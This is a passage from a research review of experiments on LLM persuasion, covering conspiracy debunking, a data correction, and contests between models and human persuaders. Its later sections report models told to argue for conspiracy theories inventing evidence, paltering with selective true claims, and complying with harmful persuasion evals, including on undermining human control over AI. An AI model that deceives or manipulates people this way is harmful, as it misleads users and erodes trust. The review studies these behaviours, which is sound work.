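The fact-checker's ratings are reassuring about the kind of argument the model made, but they covered only a small sample of conversations, which the researchers picked as representative examples from well over a thousand with the persuasive model. The ratings also did not cover omissions, and a list of true claims can leave out facts that support the other side.

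The researchers also had GPT-4 Turbo read the transcripts and rate how much the model had relied on various tactics to persuade people. It rated the use of evidence-based alternative explanations as extensive in 83% of conversations, and encouragement of critical thinking as at least moderate in 99%. Attempts to find common ground or express understanding were less prominent, and appeals to emotional needs were rarer still. One participant, who had been discussing the Illuminati, said it was "the very first time I have gotten a response that made real, logical, sense".

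These ratings don't show that evidence persuaded people, though they are consistent with that theory. Every conversation mixed facts with politeness, fluency and attention to what the person had written, and how often a tactic appeared doesn't show whether it worked. The same model that did the persuading also produced the ratings. The researchers checked only a small sample by hand, and they caution that the results "may lack validity". Their 2026 experiments revisited the question by removing possible causes one at a time.

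A few participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, and the model still had instructions to argue against the belief. If people respond to good evidence, the model should have failed to persuade them, and belief in these conspiracies rose by 6.5 points on average. But only 1.2% of the theories in Study 2 were true conspiracies, named by fewer than 20 people, and the interval for the average change runs from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52. The paper puts more emphasis on the significant difference between this result and the effect on other theories, though a group this small can't show much about how well true beliefs withstand the model's arguments.

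The plausibility of the theories, which GPT-4 Turbo rated on a five-point scale, gives a better comparison. For the least plausible theories, about 30% of the total, the effect was 16.3 points. For those in the second most plausible category, a mixture of true statements and harmless theories, it was 5.5 points and not statistically significant. One would expect this pattern if the strength of the available evidence mattered. The comparison doesn't cover a model that is free to lie, and the paper describes the balance between true and false persuasion as a key open question. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues later found that models could raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it.

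### The errors in the data and the correction

In June 2026 *Science* attached an expression of concern to the paper. Journals use this notice to warn readers of a possible problem while they look into it. It is not a retraction. Others had told the authors about inconsistencies in the paper and problems with the public dataset, which made it hard to reproduce some of the published values. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* describes two faults the authors found when they investigated. The analysis code had not applied the screening criteria as the paper described, and an error in merging code had added extraneous, spliced rows to the published data.

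The accepted manuscript gives inconsistent participant counts. The abstract reports 2,190 participants, but the two studies in the methods section add up to 2,327. For Study 1, the listed exclusions leave 753 people, but the text gives 774. For Study 2, the text gives 1,553, but the numbers of men, women and others sum to 1,407. The lower figure matches 1,553 minus the 9.4% who said that the model had summarized their belief inaccurately, a group the manuscript reports as excluded. Phelan doesn't say whether this discrepancy was one of the inconsistencies that prompted the notice.

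Applying the screening criteria inconsistently changes which people the average describes, but it gives no obvious advantage to either group. All the main criteria depend on answers people gave before the conversation: whether they had described a real conspiracy theory, how strongly they believed it, and whether the summary was accurate. Spliced rows are potentially worse, because they can count someone twice or combine answers that don't belong together.

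The researchers sent *Science* a corrected analysis, rebuilt from the raw data. They reported that the new results matched the old ones in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. Costello told Retraction Watch that "none of the findings or conclusions will change" while the journal was still evaluating the new analysis.

On 29 September 2026, the researchers added corrected files to their public data archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The original and new numbers of participants are below.

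| | As first published | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 774 | 748 |
| Study 2 | 1,553 | 1,346 |
| Total given in the abstract | 2,190 | 2,044 |
| Average reduction given in the abstract | about 20% | about 20% |

The corrected studies include 2,094 people, but only 2,044 of them rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The files also document how the authors dealt with people who had started the survey more than once. The paper had described its standard errors as robust, meaning that they allow for ratings that vary more in one group than in the other, but the original code used ordinary standard errors, and the corrected analysis does too.

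The archive's revised abstract still states that the effect lasted two months and extended to deeply held beliefs. But "about 20%" is too coarse to show whether the original figures of 16.8 and 12.3 points changed by a fraction of a point or by one or two points. The authors posted the detailed list of corrections and the summary of results in a separate package on Zenodo, a public research archive, with the code, corrected figures and replacement supplementary materials. *Just the Facts*, which Costello, Pennycook and Rand released in November 2026, still cites the original d values of 1.15 and 0.79.

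Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that journals should rerun a paper's full analysis from the original data and code before accepting it. Doing so could have caught this paper's errors two years earlier. He also said he and his students had reproduced the paper's results in two independent experiments. Those experiments used new participants, so faults in the 2024 dataset could not have affected them.

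## Later conspiracy experiments, including models told to argue for the theory

The 2024 trial could not show which part of the conversation changed people's minds. Later experiments varied the parts separately and tested the method on beliefs that seemed harder to change. In 2026, researchers also had models argue that conspiracy theories were true.

### What happens without the facts

The first experiment in *Just the Facts*, by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, randomly assigned each participant to one of eight versions of the conversation with GPT-4. The standard version closely copied the 2024 trial, and each of the others changed one thing. The analysis covers 1,290 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and whose first ratings averaged 81.8.

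| Version | Change from the standard version | Average fall in belief, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 10.9 (8.7 to 13.1) |
| Inform only | Instructions to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 (7.9 to 15.3) |
| Short replies | Instructions to keep replies as short as possible | 13.8 (9.6 to 18.1) |
| Open aim | A warning that the AI would try to change people's minds | 9.1 (5.7 to 12.5) |
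| Debate | An introduction that called the exchange a debate | 11.9 (8.0 to 15.7) |
| General statement | A rated sentence without the participant's own evidence | 13.3 (9.7 to 16.9) |
| Early rating | First rating before participants set out their evidence | 10.3 (6.8 to 13.8) |
| No facts | Instructions to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 (1.4 to 6.3) |

Only the no-facts version was clearly weaker. In that version, the model still told people their theory was false, but 5.7% of those who had leaned toward it ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 16.5% in the standard version.

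In a 2025 preprint, which counted 1,297 participants, the same three researchers reported that the no-facts version had no effect. The current analysis finds a small but statistically significant fall in belief. Some of that fall may be regression to the mean, which the researchers couldn't check for because nobody in this experiment had a neutral chat. In a second experiment, belief fell by 1.4 points among participants who had a neutral chat.

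This is good evidence that the replies persuade mainly through their content. But the no-facts instruction also changed the model's tactics. GPT-4o rated the model's opening messages for 16 tactics, and without facts the model used far more stories and metaphors than usual (1.8 standard deviations more). The instruction ruled out reasoning as well as evidence, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a new fact from that of a good argument.

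The experiment also doesn't show that the other changes made no difference. Most groups had only about 130 people, enough to reliably detect only gaps of at least 6 or 7 points, which is more than half the standard effect. A warning about the AI's aim could well reduce the conversation's effect slightly without this experiment detecting it.

Shortening the model's replies cut its text from 1,226 to 588 words per conversation and its factual claims from about 26 to 18, with no sign of a smaller effect. Past a certain point, more claims may not help against a conspiracy theory, although in large political experiments the models that made more claims tended to persuade more.

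The second experiment, with 903 believers and the newer GPT-5.2, tested whether lowering belief requires a conversation. Some people had the usual exchange, and others got a single reply to the reasons they had written down. Compared with a neutral chat, the conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points (interval 9.7 to 16.5) and the single message by 10.3 (6.9 to 13.7). The difference between the two was just short of statistical significance. Fewer people dropped out after the single message (0.8%) than in the conversation (5.1%).

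So a static message can have most of the effect of a conversation, provided the model writes it in answer to one reader's own reasons. Hackenburg and Margetts tested a different kind of personalization. They gave GPT-4 a reader's age and religion but not the reader's views on the issue.

In the second experiment, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found no tendency for people who had already heard the counterarguments to change their minds less, though one would be expected if the conversations work by supplying evidence. Perhaps the counterarguments they had heard didn't address their particular reasons for believing the theory. Those who remembered the counterarguments as weak did change their minds less. Having friends and relatives who shared the theory made no significant difference. Even among the quarter of participants with the most such friends and relatives, the conversation reduced belief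 by 7.3 points more than the neutral chat did. The researchers had not preregistered any of these comparisons.

### Whom people think they are talking to

People may see a computer as impartial, or find it less embarrassing to back down in front of one. If either of these explains the effect, the same words should persuade less when they seem to come from a person.

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), 955 participants each exchanged two rounds of messages with GPT-4o. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, and also varied whether the model wrote in a humanlike style. About half the participants discussed a conspiracy theory, and the rest discussed another belief that most experts would reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim.

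Belief in the conspiracy theories fell by 10 points and belief in the other claims by 5. Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference. Many people seem to have accepted the story. In the "expert" group, 45% later wrote about their partner as a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell.

The main weakness of this experiment is dropout, which reached 47.5% in the "expert" group and 42.7% in the "AI" group. Boissin and colleagues reran the analysis as if nobody who left had changed their mind, and still found no effect of the label. But this assumption pulls the average change in both groups toward zero, which makes a difference between them harder to detect, so the check is less reassuring here than in a comparison with a neutral chat.

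Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), a Dutch and German team, got a different result in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. They recruited 554 people in the United States and Britain who disliked the COVID-19 vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory about the pandemic. They expected labelling the chatbot as an AI to reduce belief more, because people would feel less judged. When they presented Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as an AI, belief fell by 7.9 points more than in a control group that chatted about the fire department. When they presented the same model as a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker, the difference was 13.8 points.

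To convince participants that they were talking to a human, the researchers added delays and occasional spelling mistakes, and ran the study only during office hours. They then excluded 87 people who doubted it. This could make the randomly assigned groups less comparable, because people who see through a deception may also be harder to persuade, and similar people stayed in the AI group. Judging by the paper's degrees of freedom, about 180 people remained in the human-label group. If the 87 had not changed their minds at all, including them would cut that group's average fall from about 13 points to about 9, compared with 7 in the AI group. The extra persuasiveness of a human label is therefore uncertain.

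Participants also rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, and those who saw their partner as neutral changed their minds more. Ballot and colleagues suggest that attitudes toward chatbots have become more negative since the earlier experiment, or that people are warier of them on health topics. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* also supports the idea that a reputation for bias makes a chatbot less persuasive. Participants who got the stronger of its two treatments rated the model as less persuasive (d = −0.31) and had slightly less trust in chatbots afterward.

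Neither experiment on labels supports the idea that people change their minds because they defer to a machine. If knowing that the arguments come from an AI has any effect, it makes them less persuasive.

Ballot and colleagues' experiment is also valuable because they worked independently of Costello, Pennycook and Rand, who co-wrote the papers on every other debunking trial described here. The Dutch and German researchers adapted the trio's procedure, using another company's model and a narrower subject, and still found a clear effect. It was smaller than in the 2024 trial, with 12% of the AI-label group ending up below the midpoint, against fewer than 1% of the control group. The other independent repeats are Brendan Nyhan's two experiments at Dartmouth, which he says reproduced the original results.

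### Prejudice and election fraud

Antisemitic conspiracy theories are centuries old and tied to hostility toward a group, so they are a hard test of an approach based on facts. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested the approach in January 2025 in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism, published the results.

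The researchers showed Americans six antisemitic claims, including that Jewish families such as the Rothschilds manipulate world events. About half rated at least one claim above 50. These 1,224 people explained their belief in their own words. One group then talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers had told to argue against the belief. A second group had a neutral chat about working from home. A third had the same neutral chat and then read a message saying that an AI had identified their belief as a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous.

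The debunking conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points compared with the neutral chat (interval 10.5 to 15.7), close to the results of the 2024 trial. Compared with the chat plus the warning, the difference was 9.3 points, so the warning alone accounts for a fall of about 4 points. This is some evidence that people weren't just lowering their ratings to please the researchers, a possibility the 2024 trial had left open. The warning made it obvious what the researchers wanted to hear, so if people had only been trying to please them, it should have worked about as well as the conversation. The test isn't perfect, because some people may have resented the warning and refused to change their ratings.

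On average, the conversation did not make people view Jews more favorably. But among the 266 participants who started with an unfavorable view, favorability rose 7.3 points more than in the neutral group. Rabb and colleagues had planned to check whether the effect depended on starting attitude. The conversation reduced conspiracy belief less among the most antisemitic participants and the strongest believers.

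Five weeks later, 896 people answered again. Average belief in the debunking group had fallen from 82.3 before the conversation to 67.4 right after it, and was now 70.3, so most of the fall remained. But ratings in the neutral group had also drifted down, which narrowed the gap between the groups. The researchers estimate that 49% of the original effect remained. In the 2024 trial, the effect had barely faded after two months.

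Claims of fraud in the 2020 election are another test, because many Republican politicians supported them. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, ran two experiments before the 2024 election with 1,802 Republicans who endorsed such claims. In one version of the conversation, the AI tailored its information to the person's claim, and in another it also appealed to the person's values. Both versions reduced belief more than a neutral chat or a plain statement that the claim was wrong. The appeal to values had no detectable additional effect, which fits the evidence that facts and reasoning matter most.

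### Theories about events in the news

A method that relies on facts should work less well days after a shooting, when little has been written about the event, than for the Kennedy assassination, where a model can draw on decades of writing. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested this method after the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

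Both events were too recent to be in the models' training data, so the researchers gathered news reports and put the main facts into the system prompt. They separated confirmed facts from rumors that journalists or investigators had disproved, and from open questions such as the gunman's motive. In the Trump experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had no other source. Its prompt, written in a hurry, also contained made-up code words such as "MEGAPERSUASION", and the researchers did not test whether these affected the model. In the Kirk experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro could also search the web to check facts, but it still wrongly told 34 participants that Kirk had not been murdered.

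Of the 789 participants in the Trump experiment, 472 held a conspiratorial view of the shooting. The Kirk experiment had 1,042 participants with conspiratorial views. Some of them talked to the persuasive model, some debated cats versus dogs with it, and some read a sourced list of 15 facts about the event.

| | Trump attempt | Kirk killing |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in belief compared with the neutral chat, in points | 7.0 | 7.5 |
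| Reduction in belief compared with the list of facts, in points | 5.6 | 6.5 |

The conversations worked, though less well than conversations about older theories. The list of facts barely worked, with an effect of about one point, calculated by subtraction. Accurate, sourced facts are evidently not enough on their own. The model could pick out the facts relevant to a person's own suspicion and explain why they mattered, which a general list can't do.

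The model also relied less on facts when few were available. Costello, Rabb and colleagues had GPT-4o label every sentence the models wrote, and compared the results with earlier conversations about well-known theories. After the assassination attempt on Trump, the share of sentences that used evidence or logic was 9.7 percentage points lower than in those conversations. The model more often urged people not to jump to conclusions, asked them questions or told them to rely on credible sources. After the Kirk killing, when more was known, its tactics looked much like those in the earlier conversations.

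This complicates the result of the no-facts experiment. If a conversation still moves people by 7 points when there is little evidence to offer, pointing out that a theory lacks support must have some effect too. The researchers suggest that people may also be easier to sway before they have collected evidence for a new theory. The researchers did not vary the tactics at random, so the experiments can't show which explanation is right.

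Follow-up surveys gave mixed results. Two months after the first attack on Trump, police arrested a second would-be assassin, and 270 of the original believers took a survey about the new event. Those who had had the debunking conversation had about half the odds of the control group of saying that only a powerful few would ever know the truth. An earlier preprint of the paper said they were half as likely to believe conspiracies about the event, which overstates the result. If 60% of the control group held such a view, halving the odds would lower that to about 43%, not 30%.

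The Kirk follow-up was larger and, unlike the Trump study, preregistered. It asked 872 people about a shooting at a Mormon church in Michigan about two weeks after Kirk's death. Those who had had the debunking conversation were about as suspicious of the official account as everyone else (a difference of 0.5 points, with an interval from −3.3 to 2.4). They scored 3.3 points lower on a list of general conspiracy beliefs, but this difference shrank and was no longer significant when the researchers adjusted for who had returned for the follow-up. People whose views of the Kirk killing had changed most tended to be less suspicious a month later, but this is only a correlation, and the researchers treat it as suggestive. Together, the surveys give little reason to expect that debunking one conspiracy theory makes people less likely to believe the next.

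### Models told to argue for the theory

None of these trials shows whether the method works only when the model argues for something true. A model defending the truth might have an advantage if people recognize good arguments and true claims have better ones. But a model that is free to lie can invent whatever evidence would be most convincing, and people have little chance to check it during a chat.

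Costello, Pelrine and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a model that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. They chose people in the middle because committed believers and committed skeptics differ in many other ways, which would make the effects of arguing for and against a theory hard to compare. In three of the experiments, the researchers instructed the model to argue like a confident expert and allowed it to make up evidence.

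In the first experiment, which used the version of GPT-4o with virtually no safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points (interval 12.2 to 15.1) when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The difference in size was not significant. The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o and had similar results, with a rise of 11.9 points and a fall of 12.9. OpenAI's safeguards made no practical difference, since the ordinary model argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to. One participant thought the government might be spraying chemicals from planes to control people's behavior, and their belief rose from 49 to 99 after the model supplied invented evidence.

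In the first experiment, people also rated the misleading model's arguments as stronger (4.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.8 for the model that argued against the theory) and said it gave them more new information. Their trust in AI also rose slightly more. This may be partly because everyone had picked a theory they found somewhat plausible, so the misleading model encouraged a suspicion they already had.

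The averages don't show that large shifts were more common when the model argued against the theory. In that case, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues see this as a possible advantage for truth. Part of the difference may come from the rating scale. First ratings averaged 55, so they had more room to fall than to rise, and anyone who started above 60 could not rise by 40 points.

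The earlier experiments suggest that people respond to relevant, specific evidence, but here they responded about as strongly when much of it was false. Claims therefore only have to look like evidence to be persuasive. The researchers had another model, with web access, check the claims. In the first experiment, it rated 26.5% of the claims made in support of a conspiracy theory as false, compared with 11.8% of the claims made against one.

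The false beliefs were easy to correct, at least right away. In the first experiment, the corrective conversation during debriefing lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But people misled by a chatbot outside a study will rarely be told promptly that it deceived them and then given a rebuttal of every false claim it made.

### An instruction to tell the truth

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. Belief fell by 11.0 points when it argued against the theory, about as much as before, but rose by only 4.6 points (interval 2.5 to 6.6) when it argued for the theory, compared with 11.9 before.

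This happened partly because the model often didn't follow its instructions. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to support the theory, it didn't, and it frequently argued against the theory while laying out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. But even where the model did argue for the theory, the effect was only 64% as large as it was without the instruction.

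Under these conditions, truth did have an advantage. But the comparison between experiments is weaker evidence than the comparisons within them, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the truthful or the unrestricted model. They recruited a new sample, whose average age was 48 instead of 59, and did not preregister the third experiment separately.

The advantage was also incomplete, because people still moved toward the theory even though only 5.9% of the claims supporting a conspiracy theory were now rated false. A model can mislead with true statements by picking suspicious ones and omitting context, a practice called paltering. In all three experiments, belief rose even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. Checking a chatbot's statements one by one would therefore miss some of the deception.

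### Newer models and refusals

The fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, used four of the most advanced models available in early 2026. All four had their normal safeguards in place and permission to invent evidence. Three readily promoted conspiracy theories.

| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for, in points | Fall in belief when arguing against, in points | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
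| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |

The effects were larger than GPT-4o's in both directions, but the samples were separate and these models also wrote about twice as much. More false claims did not go with more persuasion, since Claude made them about half as often as the other two models and raised belief at least as much.

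GPT-5.2, by contrast, complied in only 21.4% of conversations when told to support the theory. It openly refused in 15.6% and argued against the theory in 62.5%, and belief fell by 14.0 points on average. Truth had a large advantage with this model because of the side the model usually argued, not because participants could tell true from false. OpenAI had evidently found a way to prevent compliance, whereas its competitors' models had no comparable protection.

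Testing whether a model will try to persuade is easier than testing whether it succeeds, because the first requires no human participants. FAR.AI's Attempt-to-Persuade Eval instructs a model to persuade someone of a claim and gives it a message from a supposed user, and another model judges whether the reply tries to persuade. In the human experiments, such automatic judgments matched those of human coders 84% of the time. Kowal and colleagues reported in February 2026 that Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly all requests on plainly harmful topics, such as mass murder and human trafficking, up from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell to about 25% at a setting that made it reason for longer before answering. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 complied with fewer than 10% of requests on those topics, but they refused only 15–20% of requests on conspiracy theories and on undermining human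 control over AI.

### What people would tell others

In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. The posts were hypothetical for ethical reasons. Five language models from different companies then classified each post by which side it took.

Models changed what people said they would post much more when arguing against the theory than when arguing for it. After a model argued against it, the share of people who said they would probably post something in favor of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post something against it rose by 22.2. After a model argued for it, the share who would post in favor rose by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.1 with Gemini, but none of these increases was statistically significant. GPT-5.2 mostly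 argued against the theory even when told to argue for it, and the share who would post in favor fell by 20.8 points.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues calculate that arguing against a theory changed posts 28 times as much as arguing for it. Most of that figure reflects GPT-5.2's failure to follow its instructions. In conversations where the models did follow their instructions, the ratio was about three to one, which is still a large difference given that private beliefs moved about equally in both directions. The researchers suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. Someone who is only half convinced of a theory may therefore not post about it, whereas someone who has been talked out of one risks little by saying so.

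## Debates and contests between models and human persuaders

The conspiracy experiments didn't compare the model with a human persuader, so they can't show whether a person would have done as well at the same task. Other researchers have made that comparison, with results ranging from no difference to a clear advantage for the model. The results depend heavily on which people the researchers recruited and how much text the model could write.

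### GPT-4 against human debaters

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reported the best-known of these contests, in which 900 Americans each took part in one online debate. The 30 topics ranged from whether to keep the penny to whether colleges should consider race in admissions, and the researchers sorted them into three groups by how strong people's opinions on them tended to be. The software randomly chose whether a participant faced GPT-4 or another participant, and whether that opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Combined with the three groups of topics, this made 12 conditions.

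Participants first had a minute to rate their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5. They then argued an assigned side, whatever their own view, with four minutes for an opening statement, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. Afterward they rated their agreement again. A shift toward the opponent's side counted as persuasion.

When GPT-4 had personal data about the people it debated, their odds of agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than for people who debated a human without such data (95% interval 26.0% to 160.7%). Without personal data, GPT-4's persuasiveness did not differ significantly from a human's. An earlier draft with 820 participants, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), estimated the odds in that case to be 21% higher, with an interval from 17% lower to 77% higher. This range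 is consistent with either a sizable advantage or a small disadvantage for GPT-4.

The trial shows that GPT-4 with personal data beat the human debaters, but not that the data was the reason. The published paper originally reported that GPT-4 did better with the data than without it, a difference that was just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) acknowledged in *Author Correction* that this p-value came from a calculation error. The correct p-value is 0.07, and the interval for the effect of personal data runs from 2.9% lower odds to 127.6% higher.

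The human debaters were also weak opponents. In the draft's data, people who debated another human moved 0.22 points away from their opponent's side on average, while those who debated GPT-4 with personal data moved 0.14 points toward its side. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people partly persuaded themselves of the side they were arguing. Since every participant had to argue a side, the experiment can't separate this self-persuasion from the opponent's effect.

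### Where "64% of the time" comes from

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An 81.2% rise multiplies the odds by 1.812. Suppose, for simplicity, that people either agree or disagree with their opponent after the debate, and that half of those who debate a human agree. Their odds of agreeing are 0.5 / 0.5 = 1. The odds for those who debate GPT-4 are then 1.812, or a chance of 1.812 / 2.812 = 64.4%. In this example, an 81.2% rise in the odds means that about 14 more people in every 100 agree.

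The paper's abstract gives the same 64.4% as the share of "debate pairs where AI and humans were not equally persuasive" in which GPT-4 did better. Since nobody debated twice, each pair must be two people, one who debated GPT-4 and one who debated a human. In the simplified example, the possible pairs divide as follows.

| Who ends up agreeing with their opponent | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|
| Only the person who faced GPT-4 | 0.644 × 0.5 = 32.2% |
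| Only the person who faced a human | 0.356 × 0.5 = 17.8% |
| Both or neither | 50.0% |

GPT-4 wins 32.2% of all pairs and loses 17.8%, so it wins 32.2 / (32.2 + 17.8) = 64.4% of the pairs that have a winner. On the real five-point scale, the share of ties would differ and the conversion is only approximate, but the 64.4% figure would still exclude ties. The 95% interval for the odds converts to about 56% to 72%.

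The publisher's press release dropped the condition and said that models were more persuasive than humans "64% of the time" when they had personal information. Articles such as Open Forum's *ChatGPT me up* repeated the sentence. A summary above the release on Scimex's *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?* called GPT-4 "64% more persuasive", which is a different claim with no basis in the result.

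### Working out what the other person wants

Good human persuaders often start by finding out what the other person knows and cares about. This draws on theory of mind, the ability to reason about other people's mental states. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OpenAI's reasoning model o3 persuades in this way.

In one experimental game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects the same three things, which in a game about AI policy were safety, speed of development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects, and the target knows only five. The researchers designed each game so that the target initially prefers a different proposal from the persuader's, and would still not choose the persuader's if it knew everything. To win, the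 persuader has to reveal two particular facts and withhold others. Which facts to reveal and withhold depends on what the target already knows and values.

In one condition the persuader could see the target's knowledge and values, and in the other it had to ask about them or infer them. In the first experiment, the target was a simple program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and changed its choice only when new facts gave it a reason to. o3 did very well when it could see this information, but no better than chance when it had to find it out. Human persuaders did moderately well in both conditions.

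The result was different with human targets. People played the target's role with assigned values in the second experiment and acted on their own in the third. o3 outperformed the human persuaders in both, but the difference was significant only when o3 could see the information about the target. People evidently respond to things that the programmed target ignored, such as rhetoric, and a model can use these without first working out what someone thinks.

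The experiments tested only one model, so they don't show that language models in general can't plan in this way. But they help explain why personalization has had such uneven results. A model that is given only someone's age and employment status, and doesn't ask the right questions, will have little information about what that person thinks.

### Paid persuaders in a quiz

The debaters in the GPT-4 trial earned the same fee whether they persuaded anyone or not, so some may not have tried hard. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid quiz-takers for correct answers and paid human persuaders when quiz-takers chose the answer they were promoting. (Other papers often cite this work under Philipp Schoenegger, another lead author.)

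The first experiment had 1,242 participants, of whom 354 were persuaders. Each quiz had ten two-choice questions, including trivia, questions designed to mislead and forecasts of future events. Some quiz-takers worked alone, and the others chatted with a human or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the software secretly told the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz-takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that its input "may or may not be helpful".

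| Condition | Correct answers | Difference from working alone, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 70.2% | |
| Human arguing for the right answer | 78.0% | +7.8 |
| Claude arguing for the right answer | 82.4% | +12.2 |
| Human arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% | −7.8 |
| Claude arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% | −15.1 |

Claude changed people's answers more than the paid human persuaders did, both when arguing for the right answer and when arguing for the wrong one. Arguing for the wrong answer had the larger effect, but this doesn't show that lies are more persuasive, because people who already get 70% of questions right have more room to do worse than to do better.

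A second experiment used DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model. The model raised accuracy by 8.3 points when arguing for the right answer and lowered it by 17.5 when arguing for the wrong one, but its overall advantage over humans was not significant. That comparison is also weaker because the second experiment had no human persuaders, so Liu and colleagues used the results of those in the first.

The models' advantage shrank as the quiz went on. On the first question, quiz-takers followed Claude's advice about 13 percentage points more often than a human's. The rate at which they followed Claude's advice then fell by about one point per question, while the rate for human persuaders held steady. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Once quiz-takers had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer despite Claude's arguments, they followed its later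 advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. There was no such drop for human persuaders. The researchers didn't preregister these analyses, but the pattern suggests that people learn to distrust a model when they catch it being wrong.

### An adviser that is always wrong

People often ask chatbots about things they don't know, so they may never catch the errors. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people still learn to distrust a chatbot when this happens. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four discussions, the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it always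 disagreed with the participant.

In the first experiment, which used GPT-4.5, participants saw the correct answer after every discussion. On the last question, 95% adopted the adviser's answer if it had always been right before, and 61% did so even if it had always been wrong. In the second experiment, participants never saw the correct answers, and the adviser's record made almost no difference: 90% adopted its answer after it had been right four times, and 89% did after it had been wrong four times.

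These success rates are so high partly because participants had been close to guessing on the last question. The researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. The third experiment, with 420 students, was a harder test. This time the last question was the one that participants had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the adviser tried to talk them out of their answer.

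| | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants saw the correct answers | 67% persuaded | 21% persuaded |
| Participants did not see them | 38% persuaded | 48% persuaded |

The difference in the bottom row is not statistically significant. People distrusted a bad adviser when the researchers showed them that it had been wrong, but four wrong answers in a row did not make them distrust it without that feedback. The discussions were short, averaging just over a minute in the first experiment, so longer use of a bad adviser might still make people wary.

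The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers and showed participants the correct answer after each discussion. Over the whole session, participants finally chose GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and a human adviser's 65% of the time. These figures include discussions in which the adviser backed the answer the participant had already given. The 263 final discussions, in which the adviser always disagreed with the participant, are a better measure of persuasion. In these, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people after getting all its earlier answers right and 55% after getting half of them right. The figures for human advisers were 51% and 45%, so a perfect record helped them little, if at all. Across both records, GPT-5 persuaded about 71% of people and humans about 48%.

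GPT-5 succeeded even though 94% of those who talked to it recognized it as an AI. But the human advisers were ordinary survey participants who had to argue about physics and probability. Even when they were defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of discussions, compared with 5% for GPT-5. One told a participant that Mount Everest "isn't even a mile tall". The experiment was therefore partly a contest of knowledge, so it is weak evidence of how GPT-5 would do against someone who knew the subject.

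Several of these contests share researchers. Cameron Jones led the adviser experiments and co-wrote the quiz and theory-of-mind papers. Francesco Salvi worked on both the debates and the quiz.

### What the average conceals

Hölbling and colleagues' meta-analysis, which included the debates and the first quiz experiment, found almost no average difference between models and humans. The 95% interval, from −0.05 to 0.09 standard deviations, rules out a large average advantage for either side in the pooled studies. But about 76% of the variation between the 12 results (the I² statistic) reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular contest.

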